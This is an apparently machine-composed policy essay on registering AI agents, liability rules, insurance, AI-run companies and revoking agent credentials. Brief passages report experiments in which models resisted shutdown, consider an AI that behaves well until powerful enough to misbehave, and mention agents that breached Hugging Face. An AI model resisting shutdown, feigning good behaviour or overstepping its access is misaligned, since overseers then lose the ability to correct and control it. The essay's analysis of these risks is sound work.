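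OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The state's claims are still allegations, and a court may reject its theory.

The civil penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted each customer misled by OpenAI's assurances, they would owe far more. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

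Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group relies on section 1714.46 and argues that OpenAI was both developer and deployer (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Perplexity could argue that its customers were the ones accessing Amazon's site, but OpenAI can't make that argument because it was running the agents itself.

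A register entry is a public statement, so a state could accuse an operator of misleading the public, as OpenAI has been accused of doing, if the operator declares that its staff watch an agent around the clock and they don't. A register would deter fewer operators if they were required to give facts that are easy to keep accurate, such as a contact address and the model in use, rather than promises about safety.

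### How the law could reward registration

Several legal designs could offset the cost of being traceable. To compare them, suppose that victims who trace an operator can prove negligence half the time, and that the other figures stay the same. An operator can then expect to pay $400 a year if registered and $100 if not.

| Illustrative rule | Registered operator expects to pay | Unregistered operator expects to pay |
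|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $400 | $100 |
| Quadruple damages for unregistered operators | $400 | $400 |
| Safe harbour for registered operators | $0 | $100 |
| Presumption that registered operators took care (victims prove fault 20% of the time) | $160 | $100 |
| Unregistered operators must prove they took care (victims win 90% of the time) | $400 | $180 |
| Presumption and reversed burden together | $160 | $180 |
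| Registered owner always liable | $800 | $100 |
| Joint liability for businesses that deal with unregistered agents | $400 | $500, mostly in surcharges |

A safe harbour exempts registered operators from liability if they meet set conditions. This makes registration attractive, but victims get no compensation from exempt operators, who also lose their financial reason to do more than the conditions require. Something similar happened with the Dutch discount for signed domain names. A narrower safe harbour could waive only fines and let victims sue. A cap on damages would be another compromise.

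Under a **presumption of compliance**, the court assumes that a registered operator took reasonable care until the victim shows otherwise. According to the Senate committee, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a presumption against liability for AI products certified by a private body designated by the attorney general. The AI AGENT Act, a draft US Senate bill, also contains a presumption. For a presumption alone to offset the effect of traceability in the example, it would have to cut victims' chance of proving fault from 50% to 12.5%, and tracing the operator would then hardly help them. With the weaker presumption in the table, victims recover an average of $160 a year from a registered operator, which is less than the $400 they would get under ordinary negligence but more than the $100 they get from an unregistered operator.

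Under a reversed burden of proof, an unregistered operator would have to prove that it took reasonable care. This helps only victims who have found the operator. Even if every unregistered operator that victims found lost in court, unregistered operators as a group would pay $200 on average, half as much as registered ones.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation counts as defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses, while compliance is only a factor the court may consider. If Congress made registration a safety requirement, a developer could lose a case because it failed to register, but registering would not guarantee that it won.

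Under registered-owner liability, the person named in the register would pay for harm the agent causes, whoever gave it instructions, much as some places hold a car's owner liable for another driver's accident. Victims would not have to work out which customer or sub-agent was responsible. An owner that sold an agent would also update the register quickly to avoid liability for what it did after the sale. But the rule doubles what a registered operator expects to pay, so few would register voluntarily, and some would name a penniless company as the owner.

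Arbel and colleagues propose a milder version, in which AIs run a legal entity called an A-corp and identifiable humans own it. Each of the A-corp's legally recognised actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to those owners. The A-corp would pay damages from its own assets, and the owners might also be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. If the owners were not at fault and the A-corp had few assets, victims would still not be fully compensated.

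Under **joint liability**, shops, payment companies and hosting firms that deal with an unregistered agent would share responsibility for harm it does to others. If a victim couldn't trace the operator, the payment company would have to pay. In the example, this would cost it $400 a year per agent, which it could pass on to operators as a surcharge. This is the only design in the table that puts much pressure on operators with no money, because they would pay the surcharge before any harm occurred. But a business that can't tell unregistered agents from people might turn away both.

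### What changes in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that it applies to products that reach the market after that date. ActuIA reports that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if the company is not at fault.

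Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier by requiring defendants to hand over relevant evidence they hold once a claimant has made a plausible case, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*. If a defendant doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A company therefore gains little by hiding its logs. But a company that never kept logs has none to hand over, so a separate duty to keep them would still be useful.

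Many of the losses that agents cause fall outside the directive. It protects natural persons, so a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on experimental models, which OpenAI had not put on the market. A consumer could claim if an agent destroyed family photographs, but ActuIA notes that the directive does not cover lost money. A customer whose shopping agent bought the wrong shoes would have to rely on contract law or national rules on fault.

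The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made fault-based claims easier to bring. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have revived the debate, including the question of who should be responsible for harm during testing.

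The centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, registering an agent in the EU makes its operator easier to sue under 27 sets of national fault rules, and the new directive gives the operator no legal advantage in return.

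## Could registration be exchanged for limited liability or insurance?

Registration makes operators easier to sue, so a government could limit their losses in return. It could cap what a registered operator owes, or have an insurer or a shared fund pay victims instead. Proposals of this kind go back to the 1990s, when "intelligent agents" were mostly programs that searched the early internet.

### Karnow's Turing Registry

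*Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996) proposed a certification scheme called the Turing Registry. A developer would submit an agent, and the registry would estimate how likely it was to cause damage, based on which decisions it could make alone, how well it responded to remote instructions and how quickly it cancelled itself after entering another network. The developer would then pay a premium that rose with the risk, which Karnow thought would rise with the agent's intelligence. An agent that could reach the controls of a nuclear power plant would cost far more to certify than one that booked flights.

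In return, the registry would put an encrypted certificate in the agent and compensate the sites it damaged. Suppose a travel agent program blocks out five floors of a hotel over Christmas to be sure of getting a room. To win in court, the hotel would have to prove proximate cause, meaning that someone's act was closely enough connected to the loss to be blamed for it. Karnow expected this to become impossible once many agents from different companies acted together, so the registry would pay whenever a certified agent was in fact involved, regardless of fault.

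Airlines, hotels and other sites would admit only certified agents, so developers would have to join to do business. The earlier example shows roughly how much pressure this would take. The agent had a 1% chance each year of doing $100,000 of harm, and its unregistered operator expected to pay only $200 a year because few victims could trace it. The Turing Registry would pay every victim, so it would need $1,000 a year for claims and perhaps $200 for its own costs. If the operator paid this $1,200 premium, certification would cost it $1,000 a year more than anonymity. If refusal by every site would cost the operator $10,000 a year (all these figures are invented), it would join once the sites refusing uncertified agents made up more than a tenth of its business.

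The premium is also higher than the $800 a registered operator would expect to pay under strict liability. In return for the difference, the operator avoids the risk of a $100,000 bill. That protection could be worth a lot to a small firm and very little to OpenAI.

Karnow admitted several limits. The registry might cap its payments or refuse to pay sites that had no backups. People harmed outside the network, such as neighbours who lose power when an agent takes over their electricity supply, might get nothing. Developers whose agents failed certification might sue. Agents also copy and rewrite themselves, so a certificate attached to one piece of code could soon be out of date. To address this, Karnow proposed tagging every message an agent sends and having sites check the tag, without identifying the program that sent it. Web Bot Auth similarly signs each request.

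A fixed premium also gives the developer no financial reason to keep improving the agent, because the registry bears the cost of any carelessness once the developer has paid. To create that incentive, the premium would have to rise after an incident or fall when the developer added a safeguard.

### The European Parliament's resolution on robotics

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution, asked the European Commission to consider a similar exchange for robots. Producers or owners would have to insure certain kinds of robot, as drivers insure cars. Car insurance covers drivers' mistakes, but robot insurance would have to cover everyone who might be responsible, from the manufacturer to the user. A fund would compensate victims when no insurance applied. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users could receive limited liability if they paid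 into a fund or bought insurance jointly.

Each robot would have a number in an EU register. Anyone dealing with the robot could use the number to find out which fund covered it, who had contributed and what the limit on liability for property damage was. This would solve a problem with private insurance, where a victim may not know that a policy exists or which insurer to ask.

The resolution opposed restricting compensation for anything other than property damage merely because a robot had caused it, so a company whose robot injured someone could still have owed the full amount despite the cap. A shopping agent would not have qualified for it, because the proposed definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support".

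Most of the controversy concerned the suggestion that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they caused. Pérez Escolar (2025), who opposes legal personality for AI, reports in *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial* that EU law has since discarded the option. The idea of capping liability in exchange for registration also went no further, and the EU's new product liability rules give operators no benefit for registering.

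### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, an AI-run company with human owners. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, whereas many US states let the owners of an ordinary limited company stay hidden. A change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record.

The owners give an AI manager a master key, and the manager can then issue narrower, temporary credentials to other agents. One credential might let an agent inspect a home network without changing settings, while another might let an agent spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check the credential against a national register, which could also publish the credential's limits.

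In law, the A-corp acts only through these credentials. If an agent signs a contract without one, the contract doesn't bind the A-corp. If the credential is valid, the A-corp can't escape the contract by arguing that the agent disobeyed its manager. This works well for purchases and loans, where the other side can insist on seeing a credential, but badly for break-ins. An agent attacking a network has no reason to present a credential, so the victim would have to trace the operator some other way. Partly for this reason, Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public.

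### Why owners and agents would guard the key

Whoever holds the master key can spend everything the A-corp owns and commit it to new debts. The owners would lose their investment if the wrong person got the key, so they have a reason to choose a careful manager.

Arbel and colleagues expect the AI manager to be careful too. Any system that pursues a goal needs money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. If the manager shared the master key with an agent that had different goals, that agent could spend the money on something else, and the manager would have no legal way to recover it. The A-corp would also have to pay damages for that agent's wrongdoing out of its assets.

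In one example, two copies of Claude have different instructions. One is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the A-corp's key, it might let the other copy research cars to the airport but not buy plane tickets. Some managers will misjudge whom to trust, and their A-corps will run out of money. Over time, most surviving A-corps should have managers who share keys only with agents that have compatible goals.

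No A-corp exists, so this is a prediction. It seems most plausible for agents that run a business for years. A manager that exists for one afternoon may have little use for money next year, and an attacker might trick even a careful manager into handing over the key. Arbel and colleagues also acknowledge that the human owners could take all the money out as dividends, leaving the manager with nothing to protect.

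### Tying acts to people and telling agents apart

Arbel and colleagues argue that "thin" identity, which links an agent's action to a human, isn't enough, because owners can't foresee or prevent everything their agents do. They want the law to influence the agents as well, which requires "thick" identity, a way of telling which AIs act together toward the same goals.

The article uses identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the difficulty. If Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to protect Betty, and a court would have to punish both to deter either. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. The article cites experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that no other copy existed.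 This suggests that the existence of copies affects how some models behave.

A court can penalize an A-corp without counting the agents behind it. If the court takes money from the A-corp, any agents that depend on that money have a reason to prevent the next offence, whether they are copies of one model or products of rival companies. But the penalty works only while the A-corp has money to take.

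### What a thinly funded company leaves to its victims

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corp owners limited liability, so owners could lose what they invested but not their other savings. They expect this to attract operators, just as it encourages people to start ordinary businesses. They also argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented would not make them more careful. Courts could still hold owners personally liable if, for example, the owners ordered the wrongdoing, mixed their own money with the A-corp's or underfunded it. If these exceptions proved too weak, Arbel and colleagues would accept broader ones or even unlimited liability.

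Operators can already get most of the benefit of limited liability without registering an agent, because anyone can run one through an ordinary limited company. In many states the owners can also keep their names private, so an operator that wants both privacy and a cap on liability would choose the company over registration. Limited liability would therefore attract few registrants unless the law denied it to companies that run unregistered agents.

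The cap also leaves victims to bear any losses the company can't pay. The same agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $100,000 of harm, and a safeguard costing $500 a year would prevent that harm entirely. The table shows the position before anyone buys the safeguard, using invented figures and a 5% yearly cost of tying up money. For simplicity, it assumes that every victim finds the company and wins their case.

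| Illustrative arrangement | Owner's expected payment or premium | Yearly cost of tying up money | Expected harm left with victims | Is the $500 safeguard worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich owner with unlimited liability | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Company with $5,000 | $50 | $250 | $950 | No |
| Company with $60,000 | $600 | $3,000 | $400 | Yes |
| Company with $5,000 and $100,000 of insurance | $1,200 | $250 | $0 | Only if it cuts the premium by more than $500 |

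If the agent causes the harm, the company with $5,000 pays that amount and goes bankrupt, and the victim bears the other $95,000. Preventing the harm saves the company's owner only $50 a year, so the owner won't spend $500 on the safeguard.

A minimum capital requirement would change that decision once it exceeded $50,000. But an owner who set aside $60,000 would give up $3,000 a year to guard against harm that averages $1,000, and many small operators don't have $60,000. A lower minimum would be cheaper, but it would leave victims bearing more of the harm and might not make the safeguard worth buying.

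Insurance costs each operator less than keeping its own reserve because operators share the risk. If 1,000 operators with the same risk each pay $1,200, the insurer collects $1.2 million and can expect ten claims totalling $1 million. None of the operators has to keep $100,000 in reserve. But the company with $5,000 would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would pay $1,200 to avoid an expected loss of $50. The law would therefore have to make insurance a condition of limited liability.

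### What an insurer needs to know

The calculation for the pool assumes that accidents happen independently, as most car crashes do. If all 1,000 operators used the same model and one flaw made every agent misbehave in the same week, the claims would total $100 million. The insurer could limit its total payout, but some victims would then go unpaid. It could also spread its risk by insuring agents built on different models, but it would need to know which model each agent uses.

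Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. A company's business insurance might therefore not cover what its AI agent does.

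Specialists began to sell separate cover in 2025. Armilla offered a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. It assesses the system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combined insurance with audits against AIUC-1, its own standard for agents, which includes logging requirements. These firms know who their customers are because an insurance contract names the policyholder. A stranger harmed by an agent does not know who the policyholder is, so the European Parliament's public registration number would still be useful.

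Logs help an insurer set a fair price. In the example, the $500 safeguard saves the insurer an average of $1,000 a year, so the insurer could afford to cut the premium by $900, but it would first want evidence that the operator had installed the safeguard and kept it on. Being able to shut an agent down reduces the size of claims. If an agent does $1,000 of damage an hour, stopping it after five hours instead of 100 reduces the claim from $100,000 to $5,000. Karnow's questions about remote instructions and self-cancellation were meant to measure something similar.

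However, an insurer has less reason to care about harm above its payout limit. Neither premiums nor minimum capital requirements would give operators enough reason to guard against a catastrophe that exceeds what the whole insurance industry could pay. Anthropic has warned its investors about this kind of catastrophe.

### Argentina's companies run by AI

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would replace the country's company law. According to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, companies could operate through AI agents without any employees if they put "Automated" in their names. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that President Javier Milei promoted the idea in the Financial Times as a "non-human corporation" with optional human shareholders. He called limited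 liability a precondition for such companies to exist.

The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that under the bill, even the most autonomous type of company, which runs on a blockchain, needs a human legal representative and a human promoter to set it up. The promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Once the company is properly registered, it takes over those obligations, releasing the promoter. The promoter therefore has a strong reason to register the company, but victims of the company's later mistakes can normally claim only against its assets and any administrator who broke the rules.

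Registration under the Argentine draft would also identify the company but not its agents. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* notes that the draft would not require a unique digital ID for each agent. A shop could look up a company with "Automated" in its name and still not know whether the agent placing an order belonged to it, so an A-corp's agent would have to prove the connection each time. Marval's short summary mentions neither minimum capital nor compulsory insurance for automated companies.

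A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, comes closer to a real exchange. An automated company would have limited liability, but it would need a named person living in Argentina to answer for its lawful operation. If that position stayed vacant for more than 30 days, administrators and shareholders who had tolerated the vacancy would be personally liable for obligations that arose during it. Limited liability would therefore depend on keeping the company's details current, which a one-off registration doesn't require.

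The bill would also create a voluntary register of critical AI systems. If a company registered its systems and kept the entries up to date, courts would presume that the responsible person had taken care, unless someone proved otherwise. Companies would have to keep records from which an investigator could reconstruct important automated decisions. Companies above a certain size or level of risk would need insurance, and regulators could demand minimum capital, a guarantee or insurance for risky activities such as finance and health care. Small, low-risk businesses would be exempt from the insurance requirement, so they could have the cap without insurance to cover their victims' losses. The bill leaves the thresholds to later regulations.

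*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) describes a Senate committee hearing in June that raised concerns about the government's bill, covering liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill then stalled until the government's supporters revived it on 11 August, according to *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026). Specialists gave the committee differing views when the Senate resumed the debate, according to *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (La Prensa, 2026).

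### The dispute over legal personhood

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the Argentine plan would remove the clearly accountable human that company law exists to provide. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The lawyer Mauricio París, quoted in ECIJA's *Milei’s proposal for companies without human staff* (2026), described giving full legal personality to entities without consciousness or morality as "a surrender of the law to technology".

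In the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), Milei replied to Harari that if AI-run companies are riskier than others, victims have an even greater need for a legal entity with assets they can claim. He added that such companies might be more cautious than human managers, because bankruptcy would be like death to an AI. The first argument is sound, but in the example above those assets were $5,000 and the harm was $100,000. The second assumes that the AI's survival depends on the company's, but an owner who had invested only $5,000 could set up another company and run the same model in it.

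Arbel and colleagues answer the objection about consciousness differently, arguing that an ordinary corporation has no feelings either and that the A-corp requires only that AIs behave as if they were pursuing goals. If that is right, París's objection matters less than whether the company has enough money and whether its agents respond to the threat of losing it.

They also consider an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Managing property might help such an AI gather resources. They reply that it would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. They add that a legal way to acquire wealth would make breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from an orderly market would have reason to help stop a dangerous one. This reply depends on courts acting before the AI has moved its money or no longer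 needs it. Courts could use a register to find out who owned the A-corp and which keys it used, but not what its manager was planning.

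## Who has a reason to monitor an agent and revoke it?

Four parties can stop an agent that is doing harm. The customer can withdraw the permission they gave it, the operator can shut it down, the identity provider can cancel its credential, and a shop can refuse to deal with it. People call all four actions "revocation", but the actions take effect at different speeds and protect different people.

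### Four ways to stop an agent

The table applies them to the shopping agent.

| Act | Who can do it | How fast it works | What it costs them | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing permission | Customer | At once for new tasks, later for work already under way | The agent's help | That customer |
| Stopping the agent | Operator | Seconds, if the agent has a stop control | Lost earnings | Everyone the agent deals with |
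| Cancelling the credential | Identity provider | Minutes to days, depending on how often shops check | The operator's fees, and perhaps a lawsuit | Shops that check |
| Blocking the agent | Shop | At once | A possible sale | That shop |

The operator's stop control protects the most people, but some products lack one. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 leading agents in their index. Four others work autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer can't stop one agent without stopping all of its agents. If the operator has abandoned the agent, there may be nobody left to use the control.

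Customers can withdraw permission easily only if the agent has permissions of its own. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that agents' actions often can't be told apart from their users'. A customer who gave the agent a password has to change that password to cut the agent off, which also logs out every other program that uses it.

A shop can block one agent or many. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate channel into a service. If a malicious instruction were spreading from agent to agent, the shop could close that channel and keep serving people.

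### Orders that go through after the agent stops

Suppose the shopping agent reserves a pair of shoes and instructs the shop to charge the customer's card at midnight. At eleven, the customer cancels the task, and the operator shuts the agent down and revokes its access. The shop has already accepted the instruction, so it charges the card anyway.

Zhu and Wang (2026) analyse cases like this one in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. They point out that MCP and A2A, two common agent protocols, treat cancellation as a request and do not guarantee that the work has stopped. They propose a "fence" at every service that could still act. From a set point on, the service refuses anything that relies on the old permission, and it accounts for whatever it accepted earlier. If a service can't report what it has accepted, their system returns "indeterminate" rather than assuming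 success. In a small test without real service providers, the late action went through in three runs without a fence and was blocked in two runs with one.

The customer may also have to pay for shoes the agent buys after being revoked. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but under common law the principal can remain bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard about the revocation. Principals therefore want shops to learn of a revocation quickly. Shops have less reason to check for one, because a shop that doesn't know about it can still enforce the sale. The law could change that by treating an entry in a public register as notice to everyone.

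### Why operators delay

Suppose an agent earns its operator $2,000 an hour and causes $10,000 an hour in harm to other people. Society is $8,000 worse off for every hour the agent runs. An operator that expects to pay for 10% of the harm would pay $1,000 an hour in compensation and keep the other $1,000, so it keeps the agent running. It stops the agent only if it expects to pay for more than 20% of the harm.

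Registration can determine whether an operator has a reason to monitor an agent and revoke it. In the earlier example, victims traced 20% of unregistered operators and 80% of registered ones, and half of those who traced an operator could prove negligence. An unregistered operator therefore bears 10% of the harm and a registered one 40%.

| Illustrative operator | Share of harm it pays | Hourly gain from keeping the agent running | Decision |
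|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | 10% | $1,000 | Keeps running |
| At the threshold | 20% | $0 | Either |
| Registered | 40% | −$2,000 | Stops |
| Registered, with an insurer paying 90% of its share | 4% | $1,600 | Keeps running |

The last row shows why an insurer would want the policy to require a prompt stop.

Even the registered operator may wait if it is unsure whether an alert is genuine. It would expect to save money by stopping the agent only if it thought the alert was more than 50% likely to be genuine, whereas anyone counting all the harm would stop at 20%. Stopping can also have a one-off cost. If restarting the agent and winning back customers costs $10,000, the registered operator stops only if it expects the harm to last more than five hours.

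An operator has less reason to stop a faulty agent if doing so also stops other agents. If one switch controls 50 agents that each earn $2,000 an hour, using it costs the operator $100,000 an hour. If the faulty agent did less harm than that, even an operator that paid for all of the harm would leave it running until the operator found a way to stop that agent alone.

### Why identity providers delay

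If a large operator pays an identity provider $50,000 a year, revoking the operator's credentials puts that income at risk. The provider doesn't lose the $2,000 an hour itself, so most of the benefit of revoking goes to strangers. In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) describe the same reluctance among internet providers, which have no incentive to annoy a major customer over a dubious complaint.

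The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers vote on standards, requires issuers to revoke a web certificate within 24 hours in certain circumstances, such as when a thief has copied its key. Yet the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) states that even when the affected certificates are clearly identified, revocation "does not consistently occur as expected". It also notes that many website owners manage their certificates in ways that would prevent them from replacing one within a day. An issuer that met the deadline could therefore take its own customers' websites offline.

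According to an earlier proposal published by CA/Browser Forum (2019), issuers "as an industry" had made no effort to reduce risks to users that researchers had shown them. A revocation deadline for agents' identity providers would need a penalty larger than the fees they lose by revoking. An agent causing $10,000 of harm an hour could cause $240,000 of harm within a 24-hour deadline, so that deadline would be too long for some agents.

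### Complaints from people with something to lose

Moore and Clayton measured how long illegal websites stayed online, mostly in 2007 and early 2008. They concluded that the complainant's incentives mattered more than the legal penalties or the methods criminals used to avoid removal.

| Type of website | Who was trying to remove it | Average time online |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing site on free hosting, known to the company it imitated | That company | 4 hours |
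| Phishing site on free hosting, unknown to that company | Hardly anyone | 115 hours |
| Fake escrow service | Volunteers | 222 hours |
| Site recruiting people to move stolen money | Volunteers, as a low priority | 308 hours |
| Site with child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 719 hours |
| Illegal pharmacy | Almost nobody | 1,371 hours |

Phishing sites imitate a company to steal its customers' passwords. No law prescribed how to request their removal, but the imitated companies complained promptly and hosts usually complied. Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet sites hosting them stayed online for a month on average. Sites that recruited people to move stolen money hurt banks as a group, but no bank pursued them.

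The categories also differ in how criminals hosted the sites. The pharmacies used a network that constantly changed addresses, which makes removal harder, but phishing sites on similar networks lasted only 96 hours. The phishing figures for free hosting come from one company's two brands, and the sites the company missed may have been harder to find.

If agents follow this pattern, identity providers will act quickly against an agent that defrauds a large payment company and slowly against one that makes scam calls to thousands of people. Chan and colleagues add that a victim may not know whom to contact to shut an agent down. A register could give each agent a complaints address, and a public body could pursue complaints when each victim has lost too little to keep pursuing their own.

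Complainants also need to share what they know. Banks often hire specialist firms to remove phishing sites. According to CircleID (2008), Moore and Clayton also found that sites lasted about five days longer when the bank's firm didn't know about them. Rival firms often knew about these sites but didn't tell it. Similarly, shops could block a harmful agent without telling anyone else.

### Wrongful and malicious revocation

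If complaints quickly lead to revocation, a rival can use false ones to put an honest agent out of business. Moore and Clayton recount two experiments in which researchers posted texts that were out of copyright and then complained of infringement. In 2003, a British internet provider removed an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. An American one refused to act without a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the researchers would not give. In 2004, seven of ten Dutch providers removed an 1871 text, taking between three hours and three days. The customers in these tests never objected, so real disputes might have ended differently.

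Under American copyright law, a customer accused of infringement can identify themselves and object, and the provider must restore the material 10 to 14 days later unless the dispute has gone to court. An agent that earns $2,000 an hour would lose between $480,000 and $672,000 during a wait of that length.

Temporary suspension is cheaper. Suppose the identity provider suspends the agent as soon as it receives a complaint and reviews the case within four hours. Each suspension then costs the operator $8,000 in earnings. If the complaint is genuine, the suspension also prevents $40,000 of harm, for a net gain of $32,000. Suspending first is therefore worthwhile on average if more than one complaint in five is genuine. To keep that share high, the provider could ask for evidence, such as requests that carry the agent's signature, and make complainants pay for dishonest claims. It should notify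 the operator when it suspends the agent, not beforehand, because a thief with advance notice could hurry to finish.

The register also needs to record suspension as a separate state. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that cutting an agent off doesn't delete its records. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across organisations, would record the reason and time of every change and let only an authorised party make changes. It distinguishes restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one, so an operator cleared on appeal could get its old credential back, with its history.

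Revocation can also harm people who have nothing to do with the complaint. If one customer withdraws permission from a shopping agent that serves 1,000, shutting the agent down would cut off the other 999. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking only the grant of authority that someone has withdrawn. The agent keeps working if another valid chain of permissions supports it, and loses its authority when none remains. This suits a withdrawn permission or a single leaked key, but if the agent itself is faulty, the provider has to suspend the agent entirely.

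Chan and colleagues leave open when a certificate should become invalid and what recourse people should have if it contains mistakes. A workable rule might require the provider to decide on suspension within an hour, give reasons, hear an appeal within a day and compensate the operator if the provider was careless. The provider would then have a reason to avoid wrongful revocations as well as failures to revoke.

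### What happens when nobody checks

Cancelling a credential has no effect on a shop that doesn't find out. Web browsers have had this problem with certificates for decades.

Certificate issuers publish revocation lists, which browsers can download. They also introduced OCSP, which lets a browser check a certificate with its issuer when connecting to a website. heise's *Schedule published* reports that the servers handling these checks were notoriously overloaded and unstable. The security researcher Helme describes how browsers therefore continued even when a check could not be completed, a behaviour called "soft-fail". An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore block the check and use a revoked certificate.

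A shop might make the same choice about agents. Suppose it makes 500,000 checks a year, 1% of them fail, and one agent in 10,000 has a revoked credential. Turning away every agent whose check failed would lose 5,000 visits, which cost the shop $10,000 if each is worth $2. Letting them all in would admit a revoked agent about once every two years. If such an agent costs the shop $1,000, the average loss is $500 a year. The shop saves money by letting them in, unless criminals learn to make the check fail on purpose. (These figures are invented.)

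The industry tried to fix soft-fail with an option called Must-Staple. The website would fetch a recent answer from the issuer and attach it to the connection, and the browser would refuse to connect without it. Helme notes that website owners didn't want their sites' availability to depend on a server they didn't control. Aas writes in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (2024) that the option never got wide browser support either.

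Online checks also revealed which websites people visited, and Aas gave this as the main reason when announcing the end of the service at Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt didn't keep the information, but a government could have forced it to. Running the servers had also taken considerable resources for nearly ten years. Let's Encrypt removed the servers' addresses from new certificates on 7 May 2025, as lenaunderwood announced in *Removing OCSP URLs from Certificates* (2025), and scheduled the shutdown for 6 August. It still publishes revocation lists, which don't reveal which sites a person visits because the browser downloads the whole list.

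An agent register could combine these methods. Shops could download a list every few minutes for ordinary visits and check online before a large payment. *OpenAgenet* recommends that each answer include its source, the time of the observation and how fresh it is. A shop could then accept an hour-old answer for an agent reading a product page but not for one spending $5,000. Providers can also announce revocations without being asked. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design that ties an agent's keys to secure hardware, when the identity provider revokes an agent, it sends a signal that destroys the matching keys on the agent's side.

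### Credentials that expire quickly

A browser can read a certificate's expiry date without contacting anyone else. In its 2025 ballot, the CA/Browser Forum called expiry dates "incredibly reliable" and revocation checks unreliable. It voted to reduce the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 47. Issuers approved the change by 25 votes to 0, with five abstentions, and all four browser makers that voted supported it. According to Hicks, the limit is already 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

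Issuers had been less keen ten years earlier. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 153* (2015) would have created a formal category of short-lived certificates, but issuers rejected it by 17 votes to 4, while browser makers favoured it by 4 to 1. The two ballots made different proposals, but software that renews certificates automatically has also become much more common since then.

If a thief copies a key at a random moment and nobody revokes the credential, the credential stays valid afterward for half its life on average. The next table assumes that the thief then does $10,000 of harm an hour. It also assumes that operators renew a credential after two-thirds of its life, which is fairly common for web certificates, according to Wilson (2024) in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*.

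| Life of credential | Average time left after theft | Illustrative harm | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 199 days | $47.8 million | 1 or 2 |
| 47 days | 23.5 days | $5.6 million | 12 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | $120,000 | About 550 |
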